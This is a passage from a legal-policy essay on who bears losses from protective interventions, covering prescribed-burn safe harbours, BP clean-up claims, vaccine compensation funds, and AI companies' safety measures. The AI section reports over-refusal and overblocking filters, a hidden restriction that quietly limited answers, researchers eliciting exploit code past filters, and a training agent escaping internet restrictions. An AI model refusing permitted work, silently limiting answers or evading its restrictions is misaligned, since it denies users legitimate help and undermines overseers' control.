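Court cases can't supply the missing evidence, because few are appealed and trial decisions are hard to find. *Liability and the Use of Prescribed Fire in the Southern Plains, USA* (2020) reports a postal survey of district judges in Texas and Oklahoma. Of 192 judges, 39 returned usable answers. Only four had heard a case about a prescribed fire, and each had heard one. Nearly half were not at all familiar with the practice. One Oklahoma judge wrote that burning was so widely accepted locally that nobody sought damages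 unless a fire damaged a building.

The judges also read a list of mistakes a burner might make and marked each one that would be enough on its own for a jury to find negligence. On average they marked about seven for simple negligence and between four and five for gross negligence. A gross negligence standard would therefore protect burners in some cases, but less than the term suggests. Eleven of the 17 Oklahoma judges thought a jury could find gross negligence just because the burner had not told the local fire department. Georgia's courts, which need only some evidence of care to dismiss a suit, would probably see that case very differently. A legislature that writes "gross negligence" into a statute without explaining it may therefore give burners much less protection than Georgia does.

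There were few respondents, and most had no actual cases to draw on, so their answers are a rough guide at best. The answers do support Frey's point that neither burners nor their neighbours can know in advance how a court will decide. This uncertainty burdens both groups.

### Fear without lawsuits

In 2015 the Oklahoma Prescribed Burn Association persuaded an insurer to sell a nationwide policy specifically for prescribed fire. Weir and colleagues report that the insurer sold just over 30 policies in the first year, mostly to contractors, and dropped the policy at the end of 2016. If landowners feared ruinous claims, they should have been eager to buy it.

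Several things could explain the low sales. Ordinary farm policies often cover escaped fires, though vaguely. Weir and colleagues don't report the price, and two years is a short time for a new product to become known. Insurance also pays damages but doesn't prevent lawsuits or angry neighbours. Still, such low sales are hard to reconcile with the idea that money damages are the main thing holding landowners back. For many of them, "liability" may stand for a broader unease about lighting a fire that could escape.

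Weir and colleagues also describe a case in which insurance seems to have attracted lawsuits. In March 2011 two landowners in Sutton County, Texas, hired a contractor who was neither certified nor insured to burn their land during a burn ban. On his advice they joined the local burn association, whose policy covered its members. The county judge refused them an exemption from the ban, but the contractor burned anyway. The wind shifted, and the fire escaped and burned about 405 hectares. It injured nobody and did no major property damage, but three plaintiffs sued. The defendants included the association and one of its founders, who had disapproved of the burn. The insurers paid to settle the claims, and the association lost its cover.

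The association's policy did not exclude illegal burns, and poorly drafted bylaws had made it look as if the association burned land for hire. Other associations rewrote their bylaws afterwards. One member who had done more than 30 burns without an escape stopped burning, although he had no part in the Sutton County fire. Weir and colleagues say that the case dramatically reduced burning in the region, but also that most burners not covered by the association's policy kept burning. Both may be true if the people who stopped were mainly those who had lost their insurance.

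So landowners' fear seems to follow local stories more than the odds of a lawsuit. This helps explain how a safe harbour could increase burning even though lawsuits are rare, because by passing one, a legislature also tells landowners that burning is respectable and that the law favours people who burn. But a statute doesn't end the fear. Weir found that landowners from Florida, which has one of the country's most favourable laws, also gave fear of liability as their reason for not burning.

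Weir and colleagues recommend lower liability standards for burners anyway, along with accurate information about escapes and more burn associations. Several studies they cite found that association members are much more willing to burn than other landowners, though people who join were presumably more interested in burning to begin with. Information and associations take nothing away from neighbours. If the problem is mostly misplaced fear, it makes sense to try them first, or at least to make sure landowners know what any new statute says.

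### Whether more burning reduces harm

A safe harbour that leads to more burning is worth having only if the extra fires prevent more harm than they cause. Wonkka and colleagues did not measure wildfires in the border counties they studied, and Yoder's model and figures both leave out the wildfires that burning prevented.

Frey reports broad agreement among scientists that prescribed burning is an effective way to reduce wildfire risk. Wonkka and colleagues cite work in Australian eucalyptus forest, where prescribed burning reduced both the number and the extent of wildfires. Lameiras's *Fighting fire with fire* describes a study by Yukiko Hashida of the University of Georgia that also indicates burning could play a key role in reducing wildfire risk. None of this shows how much good came from the burns that landowners lit because of a lower liability standard. Those burns may be less valuable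 than the ones people would have lit anyway, or more valuable if they are near houses, where reducing brush matters most and lawsuits are most likely.

The harm is hard to estimate because it comes mostly from rare disasters. Yoder estimates that strict liability saves about $33,000 per state per year in damage and firefighting costs using average values for the states, but only $93 using median values. A few bad years account for nearly all of the difference. The Colorado escape in 2012 killed three people and did $11.3 million of property damage. In 2022 a federal burn in New Mexico escaped, merged with another escaped burn and became the largest wildfire the state had recorded, destroying hundreds of homes. A state safe harbour for private landowners would not have affected a federal burn, but the case shows how much damage one escape can do. A six-year study of a few dozen counties could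 easily include no disaster of this kind.

Wildfire records leave out the harm caused by smoke. In January 2008, 70 vehicles collided in Florida in fog mixed with smoke from an escaped burn. Smoke also causes breathing problems in communities near large fires. Florida's safe harbour covers smoke claims, so a gross-negligence rule applies to those injuries too.

Florida's kind of safe harbour seems reasonable on balance where brush has built up and wildfires are common, because it probably increases prescribed burning and its training requirements probably reduce escapes. The case for Georgia's is weaker, since it encourages burning to a similar degree without requiring precautions. Under either rule, neighbours lose compensation for fires that escape through ordinary carelessness.

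## Who pays the injured when the intervener is protected?

If a contractor's fire destroys a neighbour's barn, a safe harbour means the contractor doesn't have to pay for it, but someone still bears the loss. Lawmakers and judges have variously left such losses with the responsible party, a compensation fund, taxpayers or the neighbour.

### BP and the clean-up workers

Judge Barbier's rulings on the dispersant and the clean-up companies left BP as the only realistic source of money for most Gulf workers who had fallen ill. BP had agreed to a medical settlement in April 2012, and Barbier approved it the following January. The settlement covered anyone who worked on the clean-up between the blowout and 16 April 2012, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana's *Order and Judgment Granting Final Approval of Medical Benefits Class Action Settlement* (2013). It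 also covered people who lived in specified beachfront or wetland areas for at least 60 days of 2010, but beachfront residents qualified only if they fell ill by 30 September of that year.

Claimants did not have to prove carelessness. They needed a listed condition, such as a skin or breathing complaint, that had appeared or worsened within a set time after exposure. The notice to claimants from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana included exposure to dispersants and decontaminants as well as oil. BP was therefore paying for injuries caused by the clean-up, which the responder clause did not clearly require it to do.

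The payments were small. According to *BP paid just $1,300 each to 79% of the Deepwater oil spill* (Loller and Phillis, 2024), workers who signed a sworn statement received $1,300 and residents $900. Claimants whose medical tests showed a longer-term illness could receive up to $60,700, or more after a hospital stay, but only 40 of about 23,000 successful claimants received the maximum. The total was about $67 million, which KFF Health News calculates as roughly $3,000 per successful claimant. The administrator at first rejected 78 per cent of some 37,000 claims, and still rejected about 36 per cent after many claimants had tried again. Its founder said it had earned $115–120 million by 2018, more than the claimants received, though this also covered running a health programme and free check-ups.

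Much of the damage to workers' claims came from a change to one word in the settlement. Early drafts required people to go to court if their disease "manifests" after 16 April 2012, and a later draft changed this to "diagnosed". BP's lawyers said that the workers' own lawyers had asked for the change, and the workers' lead lawyer testified that his side could not recall how it happened. The cut-off fell two days before the lawyers filed the settlement, so a worker first diagnosed after reading about it had already missed the date. Barbier said in 2014 that it "doesn't sound like much of a settlement", but he enforced the wording.

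BP argued that a looser rule would let law firms buy diagnoses. One Houston firm did pay nurse practitioners $20 a client and give doctors forms on which they could circle the illnesses that paid more. But the deadline also shut out honest workers who had no diagnosis because they had no health insurance.

Those workers had to sue BP individually, and they did much worse. Loller and Phillis found that courts had dismissed all but a handful of about 4,800 suits. They knew of one settlement, for $110,000, and the lawyers they interviewed knew of no trial. A few suits were still pending a year later, according to Claims Journal's *Lawsuits Against BP Over Health Impacts of Deepwater Horizon Cleanup Stalled* (2025).

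Most of these workers could not prove what had made them ill. Claims Journal (2024) reported that the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court whose territory includes Florida, faulted the workers' experts for not identifying a harmful level of exposure. The Fifth Circuit, which covers Louisiana and Texas, declined to require a specific level but still rejected the expert for a beach worker with prostate cancer because of other flaws in his analysis.

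The legal test is whether exposure more likely than not caused a particular person's illness, and the evidence researchers can gather is poorly suited to it. Coast Guard responders who reported breathing oil fumes were 40 to 50 per cent more likely than others to have certain lung and sinus symptoms. If the fumes were the reason, they caused about 29 to 33 per cent of the cases among those who breathed them (0.4 ÷ 1.4 to 0.5 ÷ 1.5). No individual can then show a probability above one half, so nobody collects, even though, on that assumption, BP's oil caused nearly a third of the cases. Paying everyone in this group who has symptoms about a third of their losses would better match the harm the oil did. The $1,300 payments did this crudely, but the amount bore little relation to the cost of a chronic illness.

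### Two vaccine funds

Lawsuits over childhood vaccines drove some manufacturers out of the American market in the 1980s and led others to raise their prices, according to *Federal Vaccine Injury Compensation Programs* (2026), a brief from the health policy organisation KFF. Congress responded in 1986 with the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program. The Congressional Research Service's *The Vaccine Injury Compensation Program and the Office of Special Masters* (2026) explains that this is a no-fault scheme in which people file a petition against the Secretary of Health and Human Services (HHS).

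The Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness (PREP) Act of 2005 covers emergencies such as pandemics and bioterrorism. It gives immunity to the makers and distributors of vaccines, drugs and other "countermeasures" that the Secretary lists, and it created a separate Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program. The counts below come from *Data & Statistics* (2026) and *Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (CICP) Data* (2026), both from the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), which helps to run the vaccine programme and decides claims in the emergency one.

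| | Vaccine programme | Emergency programme |
|---|---|---|
| Source of money | A tax on each dose | Congress's annual budget |
| Who decides | Special masters, who act much like judges | HHS staff |
| Proof of cause | More likely than not, with a presumption for listed injuries | "Compelling, reliable, valid, medical and scientific evidence", with a list for only some emergencies |
| Claimant's legal fees | The programme usually pays, even if the claim fails | The claimant pays |
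| Appeal | To the courts | Reconsideration within HHS |
| Date of the counts | 1 August 2026 | 1 June 2026 |
| Claims filed | About 30,100 | 14,760 |
| Claims decided | 26,670 | 8,004 |
| Claims found eligible | 13,310 (50%) | 149 (1.9%) |
| Claimants paid | About 13,300 | 90 |

The gap has grown since the pandemic. Pearlman (2025) reports in *Report from the Department of Justice* that 1,452 (85 per cent) of the 1,713 vaccine petitions decided between June 2024 and November 2025 succeeded. In the emergency programme, 109 of the 7,407 decisions on COVID-19 claims found the claimant eligible.

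Most claims to the emergency programme are never tested against its demanding standard of proof. HRSA refused 3,081 because the claimant had not sent the required medical records and 2,673 because the claimant had missed the one-year deadline, which together make up 73 per cent of refusals. A lawyer could have prevented many of these refusals, but the emergency programme, unlike the vaccine programme, does not pay for lawyers. Of the 1,831 claims that HRSA either accepted or refused on the medical evidence, it accepted only 8 per cent, so the standard of proof, or the quality of the claims, matters too.

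The list of presumed injuries probably explains much of the rest. If a flu shot damages someone's shoulder and the symptoms and their timing match the list, the government has to prove another cause. HHS has no such list for COVID-19 products. *HHS Misses November Target for COVID Vaccine Injury Table Proposal* (tdefender), from a newsletter critical of vaccines, reports that the department has promised one but is behind schedule.

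The claims also differ. Many recent vaccine petitions concern shoulder injuries, which are fairly easy to document, while COVID-19 claims were filed during a political fight and some probably blame the vaccine for unrelated illnesses. The older programme has also handled many unsupported claims. In 2011 and 2012 it dismissed thousands alleging that vaccines had caused autism, a link for which it had found no credible evidence, and only 28 per cent of its claims succeeded over that decade.

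The vaccine programme is generous in doubtful cases. HRSA notes that about 60 per cent of its compensation comes from settlements in which the government has not accepted that the vaccine caused the injury. Some of that money must go to people whom vaccines did not hurt. But the BP suits show that people with real injuries can go uncompensated when each of them has to prove the cause, and a fund that replaces the right to sue should lean towards paying.

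Claimants wait a long time under both programmes. A vaccine petition takes two to three years on average. GAO's *COVID-19*, a report by Congress's audit office, found that the emergency programme had decided only a quarter of its claims by June 2024. By June 2026 it had decided just over half. The vaccine programme's awards are generally much larger, averaging about $142,000 in the first ten months of fiscal 2026. KFF found that three-quarters of the emergency programme's payments were under $10,000, and that 14 claimants whom HRSA accepted received nothing because they had no eligible expenses.

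### A house in McKinney, Texas

In July 2020 a fugitive who had kidnapped a 15-year-old girl barricaded himself in Vicki Baker's empty house. The police used armoured vehicles, explosives and tear gas, and the girl survived. *Appeals Court Upholds Ruling That City Must Compensate Innocent Woman* (2026), a statement from the Institute for Justice, the law firm that represented Baker, describes officers driving over her fence and blasting down her doors. The city refused to pay for the damage, and she sued in March 2021.

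Baker relied on the Fifth Amendment, under which the government must pay "just compensation" when it takes private property for public use. She did not claim that the police had been careless. In *Baker v. City of McKinney* (2023), the Fifth Circuit noted that both sides agreed the officers had done only what was necessary, and it reversed a jury award of $59,656.59. According to her lawyers' *Application for Extension* (2024), the court rejected the city's argument that police action is always exempt and relied instead on public necessity, the doctrine that had defeated Surocco in 1853. Baker's concession that the police had acted properly therefore lost her the case. The Texas Lawbook quotes the judges as having "sympathy" for her but pointing out that she had herself maintained that the damage was necessary.

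The Supreme Court declined to hear her appeal in 2024, but her lawyers went back to the trial court with a claim under the Texas Constitution. They won damages plus interest in June 2025, according to the Institute for Justice's *Judge Rules that Woman is Entitled to Damages Under Texas Constitution* (2025). The Fifth Circuit upheld that judgment on 22 May 2026. Inverse Condemnation's *Uno Reverse CA5 Approves State Takings Remedy After Fifth Amendment Failed* (2026) quotes its finding that the federal and Texas standards "are not the same". The court relied on *Steele v. City of Houston* (1980), in which the Texas Supreme Court accepted that a city may owe compensation for property destroyed in pursuit of a suspect.

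So an owner in Texas can now collect from the city without proving fault, while an owner in a state with a narrower constitution may get nothing for the same damage. The reasoning should extend to a house that firefighters demolish to stop a fire, though Baker's case did not test this. Reason's *A SWAT Team Destroyed an Innocent Woman's Home* (2026) reports that other owners have been less fortunate. Baker, who is in her eighties, needed six years and a law firm interested in the principle to recover about $60,000. Few owners could afford to litigate that long for that amount.

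### When the victim bears the loss

Most Good Samaritan laws do not provide another source of compensation for the injured. Under California's amended statute, Alexandra Van Horn could recover from Lisa Torti only by proving gross negligence. Otherwise she would depend on her own insurance, public disability benefits, or a claim against the driver who crashed, since courts commonly hold the person who caused an accident liable for injuries during the rescue too. Neighbours harmed by a legally protected burn in Georgia or Florida are in a similar position, but they often have no one else to sue because the intervener lit the fire.

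Leaving Van Horn without payment is easier to excuse than leaving the neighbours without it. Torti took the risk for Van Horn's sake, and people in wrecked cars as a group probably gain from a rule that encourages strangers to pull them out. The neighbour whose barn burns may get some protection from wildfire, but most of the benefit goes to the rest of the district. Baker bore the whole cost of an intervention that benefited her little more than anyone else in McKinney.

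### Should those who benefit pay?

Two Fifth Circuit judges who wanted the full court to rehear Baker's case began their dissent in *Baker v. City of McKinney* (2024) with this point. They quoted *Armstrong v. United States*, a 1960 Supreme Court decision that described the Fifth Amendment as preventing the government from making a few people carry "public burdens which, in all fairness and justice, should be borne by the public". Split evenly among the residents of any city of more than 60,000 people, Baker's damages would come to less than a dollar per person.

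Compensation paid by the beneficiaries could also prevent some harmful acts. When the brush-burning contractor works under the safe harbour that requires the extra crew, the neighbours still face an expected harm of 10. A levy of 10 on the landowners whom the burn protects would compensate the neighbours in full, and the contractor would still keep its 5 and go ahead with the burn. At the pointless burn beside the barns, the client is the only beneficiary and would have to pay at least 15 for the burn and the crew, plus 10 to the fund. That is more than its benefit of 20, so it would call off the burn even if the law required no permit.

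The weak point of Porat's proposal to charge beneficiaries is that it is hard to work out who benefits and by how much. A flat tax on every property in the district would be easier to collect, but it would not prevent pointless prescribed burns. The vaccine tax comes closer to charging beneficiaries, because it applies to each dose and the people vaccinated get much of the protection.

Running a fund also costs money. So far in fiscal 2026, the vaccine programme has paid lawyers about 39 cents for every dollar it has paid to injured people, not counting the cost of officials and judges. At that rate, the levy of 10 would rise to about 14. That is still small compared with 100 of prevented damage, but these costs could cancel most of the benefit of compensating many small losses, such as spoiled food after a power shutoff.

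The strongest objection to a fund is that it gives a contractor no more reason to take care by hiring the crew than full immunity does. The vaccine tax is the same whichever company made the dose, so a manufacturer whose product injures more people pays no more, and regulators have to keep vaccines safe instead. But the safe harbour causes this problem, because the contractor's incentive is just as weak if the neighbours receive nothing. A fund at least gives somebody other than the neighbours a financial reason to inspect the work, and it could reclaim its payments from interveners who were grossly negligent.

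The case for paying the injured seems good when a protective act is planned and mostly benefits other people. The vaccine programme is the best of the models above because it has a list of injuries presumed to be caused by vaccines, lawyers whom claimants can afford, and money set aside in advance. These are hard to add after a disaster has started. KFF describes a proposal, which has not advanced, to replace the emergency programme with a fund that Congress would finance beforehand and that would start automatically when officials declared an emergency.

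## Who answers when an AI company's safety measures harm its users?

Users of an AI model have a contract with its developer, whereas a neighbour whose barn burns in an escaped fire usually has none with the contractor who lit it. Users accept terms of service when they sign up, and those terms often settle who bears a loss. The harm also usually comes from the company withholding something, whether by refusing a request, blocking one with an automated filter, closing an account, or restricting or withdrawing a whole model. The law rarely holds people liable for failing to help, so an AI company starts from a strong legal position, but that position weakens as users come to depend on what the company takes away.

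### Refused and blocked requests

When a model refuses a request, it does so as its developer trained it to. Developers test for over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports a test that used harmless questions on sensitive subjects in seven languages. On claude.ai, the company's chat site, Fable 5.1 refused 0.34 per cent of them. The rates for three earlier models were higher, at 0.47 per cent for Opus 5, 0.59 per cent for Fable 5 and 1.54 per cent for Sonnet 5.

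The card also shows that without the chat site's standing safety instructions, Fable 5.1 refused none of the harmless questions but gave a safe response to only 94.67 per cent of the harmful ones. With the instructions, that figure rose to 99.53 per cent. So the instructions prevented about 49 unsafe answers per 1,000 harmful requests and added about three refusals per 1,000 harmless ones. In real use, harmless requests far outnumber harmful ones. If one sensitive request in 1,000 were harmful (an invented figure), the instructions would cause about 70 wrongful refusals for every unsafe answer they prevented. That may still be justified, depending on how bad the unsafe answers are, but the burden falls mostly on innocent users.

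Anthropic measured those rates without its filters. A filter, which the company calls a classifier, is a separate AI system that monitors a conversation and can stop the main model from answering. Anthropic's launch post of 9 June 2026, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, describes filters for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities. The filters passed a flagged request to an older model, Opus 4.8, and notified the user.

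Anthropic knew that these filters would stop harmless requests. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked because refining the filter first would have delayed the release by weeks or months. Anthropic narrowed the filter in August, which cut diverted biology requests by about 85 per cent. The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* lists questions about symptoms and laboratory results among those that now get through more often. Fable 5 still diverted questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design, so professional biologists could not use it for much of their work.

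Error rates for the filters are harder to find than error rates for refusals. Anthropic reported at launch that more than 95 per cent of sessions involved no diversion. The remaining sessions include correct blocks as well as mistaken ones, and an average over all users doesn't show how often the filter stopped biologists. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* claims 60 per cent fewer false positives in cybersecurity, without giving the starting number. *Claude Opus 5*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, reports that filters interrupted 42 per cent of attempts at one benchmark before Opus 5 and 5 per cent with it. Even the lower figure is well above the refusal rates in the system card, although a benchmark of hard technical tasks is bound to trigger filters more often than ordinary chat.

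Users complained, and The Register's *It blocked us at 'hello'* reported that the model had refused innocuous prompts. The company acknowledged to the outlet that its safeguards were too strict. Anthropic's earlier system card for Fable 5 had claimed "very low rates of over-refusal". The card and the complaints could both be accurate, because the card described the model alone, while users were complaining about the model with its filters.

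Unlike Fable 5's other limits, its restriction on help with building frontier AI systems was hidden from users. Fortune (2026) reported Anthropic's estimate that this affected about 0.03 per cent of traffic, and its defence that the restriction avoided helping those most willing to break its terms. The company then made the restriction visible and apologised for "the wrong tradeoff". Users who don't know that an answer was deliberately limited may build on it instead of going to another tool, as they could after a visible refusal. Of the refusals and blocks described here, this one comes closest to actively harming the user.

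When a company closes an account, the user loses everything in it at once, including stored work. In January 2026, VentureBeat reported that Anthropic's abuse filters had automatically banned some customers who reached Claude through unofficial coding tools, and that the company was reversing the bans as mistakes. The filters protected the company's commercial terms at least as much as public safety. The Fable 5.1 system card has no section on accounts closed in error, so outsiders cannot compare the rate of wrongful bans with the rate of wrongful refusals.

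### Models that disappear

The largest withdrawal so far followed a government order. On 12 June 2026, three days after Fable 5's release, the US government sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that an official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone.

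Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) apologised to customers and objected to "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people" over a narrow way of getting round its filters. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon had got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. Anthropic found that its own weaker models and some competitors' models could do the same. If so, the suspension prevented little. But this is the company's account of an order it opposed, and the government's letter gave no details of its concern.

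Access returned on 1 July, after 19 days. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the outcome a fragile truce. The restored model had a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time but, Anthropic admitted, also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding. International Business Times UK's *'Do Not Small Talk Me, I'm Expensive, I'm Paranoid'* reported that the model's debugging score from BridgeMind, a benchmarking group, fell from 86.2 to 25.9 after the return. Nobody had independently verified that result.

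In September 2026, OpenAI voluntarily paused other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models after an agent in a training run got past the company's internet restrictions, according to Press Trust of India. Tool use means letting a model act through other software, such as a web browser. The press mostly treated this as a pause in training, so any harm to customers who relied on the paused functions can only be inferred.

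OpenAI upset many users in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5 and removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT. Some had become attached to GPT-4o and described the change as losing a friend. OpenAI restored it to paying customers within days, then retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026. Their distress was real, but it is doubtful that either removal was a safety measure, since companies also retire models to save money and simplify their products. A clearer example of a safety measure came in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update because it made the model flatter users too much.

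California legislators considered the effects of withdrawing a model before any of this happened. SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down fully. A developer shutting one down would have had to consider, as appropriate, whether doing so could disrupt critical infrastructure, such as a hospital or power grid. The clause did not require notice or compensation, and it did not mention ordinary users who had lost a tool or a companion.

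### What users have reported and what they may have suffered

| Measure | Case | Reported harm | Inferred harm | Published error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Fable 5.1 declining harmless questions | Refusals in the developer's own tests | A person goes without useful health or safety information | 0.34% of harmless questions on claude.ai |
| Filter | Fable 5's launch filters | Blocked everyday prompts and interrupted coding | Slower medical research and slower repair of software flaws | None as such; under 5% of sessions had a diversion |
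| Account closure | Mistaken bans in January 2026 | Lost access until the company reversed the ban | Lost work and missed deadlines | None in the Fable 5.1 system card |
| Withdrawal | Fable 5, June 2026 | 19 days without the model | Business losses among firms that had built on it | Does not apply |
| Retirement | GPT-4o | Distress at losing a familiar model | Worse mental health in vulnerable users | Does not apply |

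The reported harms are mostly lost time, frustration and grief. More serious harms, such as a patient being hurt because a filter blocked a clinician's question, are plausible but inferred. They are less likely because Fable 5's filters passed requests to another capable model, so the user lost only the difference between the two answers, and because competing models remained available. This may change as more organisations build a single model into work that cannot easily stop. A firm that had Fable 5 for three days in June had little time to come to depend on it, but the same Friday evening order would have been much more disruptive after three years of use.

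### What the terms of service settle

Terms of service for online products commonly let the company refuse requests and suspend the service. They also disclaim any promise that the service will always work and cap damages at a small sum, often tied to what the customer has paid. A user who sues over a refusal therefore has trouble showing that the company broke a promise. Someone who paid for a model and lost it for 19 days might reasonably ask for a refund, but on a $100 monthly subscription that would be at most about $63, and less if the other models kept working. A company that was obeying a government order will usually be excused from any liability beyond the refund.

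Contract terms don't always protect a company from liability. Courts in many American states will not let a company contract out of liability for gross negligence or deliberate wrongdoing, and they are often reluctant to enforce a waiver when someone suffers physical injury. Consumer law in other countries can override an unfair cap on liability. A contract also generally binds only the people who accept it. If a clinic subscribes to a model and a patient is harmed when the model becomes unavailable, the clinic's agreement with the developer doesn't automatically bar the patient's claim.

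### Negligence, and help that people rely on

A patient without a contract would have to sue for negligence. The first obstacle is that there is generally no duty to rescue a stranger, the rule that protected the bystanders in Florida who watched a man drown. The company did not cause the illness the user asked about, and someone whose question a model refuses to answer is usually no worse off than if the model did not exist.

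Section 323 of the Restatement, the rule that exposed Lisa Torti to a lawsuit, offers a way around this problem because it also covers harm people suffer because they relied on the help. Suppose a company advertises its model as a tool for spotting dangerous drug interactions, and a pharmacist stops using her old software. If the company switches off the model without warning and she misses an interaction that harms a patient, the patient could reasonably argue that the company made things worse by offering protection and then removing it. The section covers only physical harm, though, so it would not help a business that lost a week's sales.

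Even physically injured users would have to show that the safety measure was unreasonable. Suppose a filter wrongly diverts a million requests, and each diversion costs its user 50 cents' worth of time, for a total of $500,000. If the disaster the filter guards against would cost $1 billion, the filter is worth having as long as it lowers the chance of that disaster by more than one in 2,000. No jury could measure a change that small, and the developer's own experts probably couldn't either. A court is more likely to consider simpler questions, such as whether the company warned users, offered a substitute, or knew about a defect for months and didn't fix it. On those points, Anthropic did fairly well with its biology filter and badly with its hidden limit on AI development.

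Most users lose only time or money. American courts generally do not award negligence damages for purely financial loss, which they expect the parties to allocate by contract. A business that wants compensation after an AI company withdraws a service therefore has to show breach of contract, fraud or conduct worse than carelessness.

Product liability, the law that makes sellers pay for injuries from defective goods, could avoid the argument about duty. It requires a product, and courts have often treated software as a service instead, though that is changing. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida let product-liability claims proceed against a chatbot's maker over a teenager's suicide. That plaintiff complained of too little protection, whereas a user harmed by excessive protection would have to argue that the filter itself is defective and show that a safer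 design would have blocked fewer harmless requests without letting dangerous ones through. The developer could answer that the model wouldn't be safe enough to sell without the filter. Product liability also usually doesn't cover purely financial losses.

### The CrowdStrike update

The closest litigated case concerns a faulty update that the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike sent out on 19 July 2024 to Falcon, its program that watches computers for attacks. According to ITPro's *Shareholder lawsuit over 2024 CrowdStrike outage dismissed*, the update knocked more than 8.5 million Windows machines offline and cost the affected companies an estimated $5.4 billion. Newsmax's *CrowdStrike Defeats Lawsuit Over Major Outage* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, lists airlines, banks, hospitals and emergency phone lines among the disrupted services. Delta Air Lines cancelled more than 7,000 flights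 and put its loss at about $500 million.

Delta sued CrowdStrike in Georgia in October 2024, but the contract was an obstacle. Ilia Kolochenko, a cybersecurity lawyer, told Security Management that the negligence claim looked like "a long shot" and that most security vendors' contracts exclude or cap such damages, though he added that the evidence could change this. In May 2025 Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe let much of the case go ahead. KSL's *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* reported that Delta could try to prove CrowdStrike was grossly negligent in sending out the update. If Delta succeeds, it will have a much better chance of avoiding any cap on damages in the contract.

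CrowdStrike also argued that its subscription agreement authorised it to update Delta's systems. ch-aviation reported that the court still found Delta's allegations of unauthorised and reckless access sufficient, because Delta alleged CrowdStrike had secretly changed how it delivered updates. An AI company whose terms let it alter a model at any time could face the same argument if it made a change that customers had not agreed to and could not see.

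The ruling was a partial win for Delta. Transportation Today's headline, *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta’s $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike*, was nearly the opposite of KSL's. Ellerbe limited the fraud claim to statements from 30 June 2022 onwards, and Delta had already withdrawn its product-liability claim, so the case will not decide whether a security update is a product. More importantly, she decided only whether the allegations, if true, would support a claim. Computer Weekly's *Texas judge throws out second lawsuit over CrowdStrike outage* reported in January 2026 that Delta's case was still under way.

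Delta's own conduct will also matter. CrowdStrike and Microsoft have both claimed that the airline rejected their offers of help. A customer that could have limited its losses but didn't will usually recover less, and the same would apply to a firm that built its business on one AI model and kept no alternative.

Airline passengers did worse. In June 2025 Robert Pitman, a federal judge in Texas, dismissed their suit because the Airline Deregulation Act, a federal law that limits states' control over airlines, overrode their claims. They appealed. That law would not help an AI company, but people whose bank or doctor uses a model that suddenly stops working are in a similar position to the passengers, because they have no contract with the company that caused the disruption. In January 2026 Pitman also dismissed a suit by shareholders because they had not shown that the company meant to defraud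 them.

Some victims may recover their losses from other sources. Law360's *United's CrowdStrike Losses Not Covered, Cyber Insurer Says* reports that an insurer argues it owes United Airlines nothing because third parties have already compensated the airline in full.

Delta's case against CrowdStrike is a better guide to a bungled filter update than to a deliberate shutdown. CrowdStrike crashed its customers' computers by accident, and the outage protected nobody, so the company resembles the contractor who left out the extra crew. An AI company that withdraws a model because it is dangerous is more like PG&E cutting the power before a windstorm. If Delta's case ever reaches a verdict, it should show how much testing a company must do before it changes protective software that millions of people rely on.

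### Does Section 230 protect a refusal?

Section 230(c)(2) of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 gives American internet companies a safe harbour for blocking material. Part (A) protects an online service that voluntarily and in good faith restricts access to material it considers obscene, violent, harassing or "otherwise objectionable". Part (B) protects those who give other people the technical means to restrict such material. Unlike the better-known section 230(c)(1), part (A) is not expressly limited to material that somebody else provided.

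Two cases from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, show how far the protection reaches. Zango offered free videos and games to people who agreed to see advertisements, and Kaspersky's security software blocked its programs as malicious. Zango sued for interference with its business. In *Zango v. Kaspersky* (2009), the court held that Kaspersky was immune under part (B). It reasoned that a security company whose program gets updates from the company's servers counts as an online service, and that software can be objectionable material. It noted that part (B), unlike part (A), contains no good-faith language. Judge Raymond Fisher agreed with the result but warned that companies might use the immunity to block competitors.

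That problem reached the court a decade later in *Enigma v. Malwarebytes* (2019). Malwarebytes, another security company, had changed its criteria and begun flagging programs sold by a direct competitor, Enigma Software, as potentially unwanted. Enigma alleged a commercial motive. A divided court refused to dismiss the case, holding that "otherwise objectionable" does not cover material that a company blocks for anticompetitive reasons. The dissenting judge thought the statute was broad enough to protect Malwarebytes and that Congress should do any narrowing. In 2023 the court revived most of Enigma's false-advertising case, because calling a program "malicious" or a "threat" could be a factual claim that a court can test.

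An AI developer can make a reasonable case for protection under part (A). It runs an online service, it blocks material that it considers dangerous, and the statute asks what the company itself considers objectionable. The argument fits some measures much better than others:

- Closing the account of someone who posts abusive prompts is close to what social networks do when they remove a user, and courts have applied section 230 to that for years.
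- A filter that stops an answer the model has already written restricts material that exists, even though the company's own system produced it.
- A model's refusal is harder to fit, because no material exists yet to restrict. The user is complaining that the company declined to make something.
- Withdrawing a whole model is the weakest fit. *Zango* allows software to count as material, but a company that withdraws its own product seldom finds the whole product objectionable.

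The June suspension of Fable 5 would probably fall outside part (A) for another reason. The statute protects action "voluntarily taken", and Anthropic acted because the government ordered it to.

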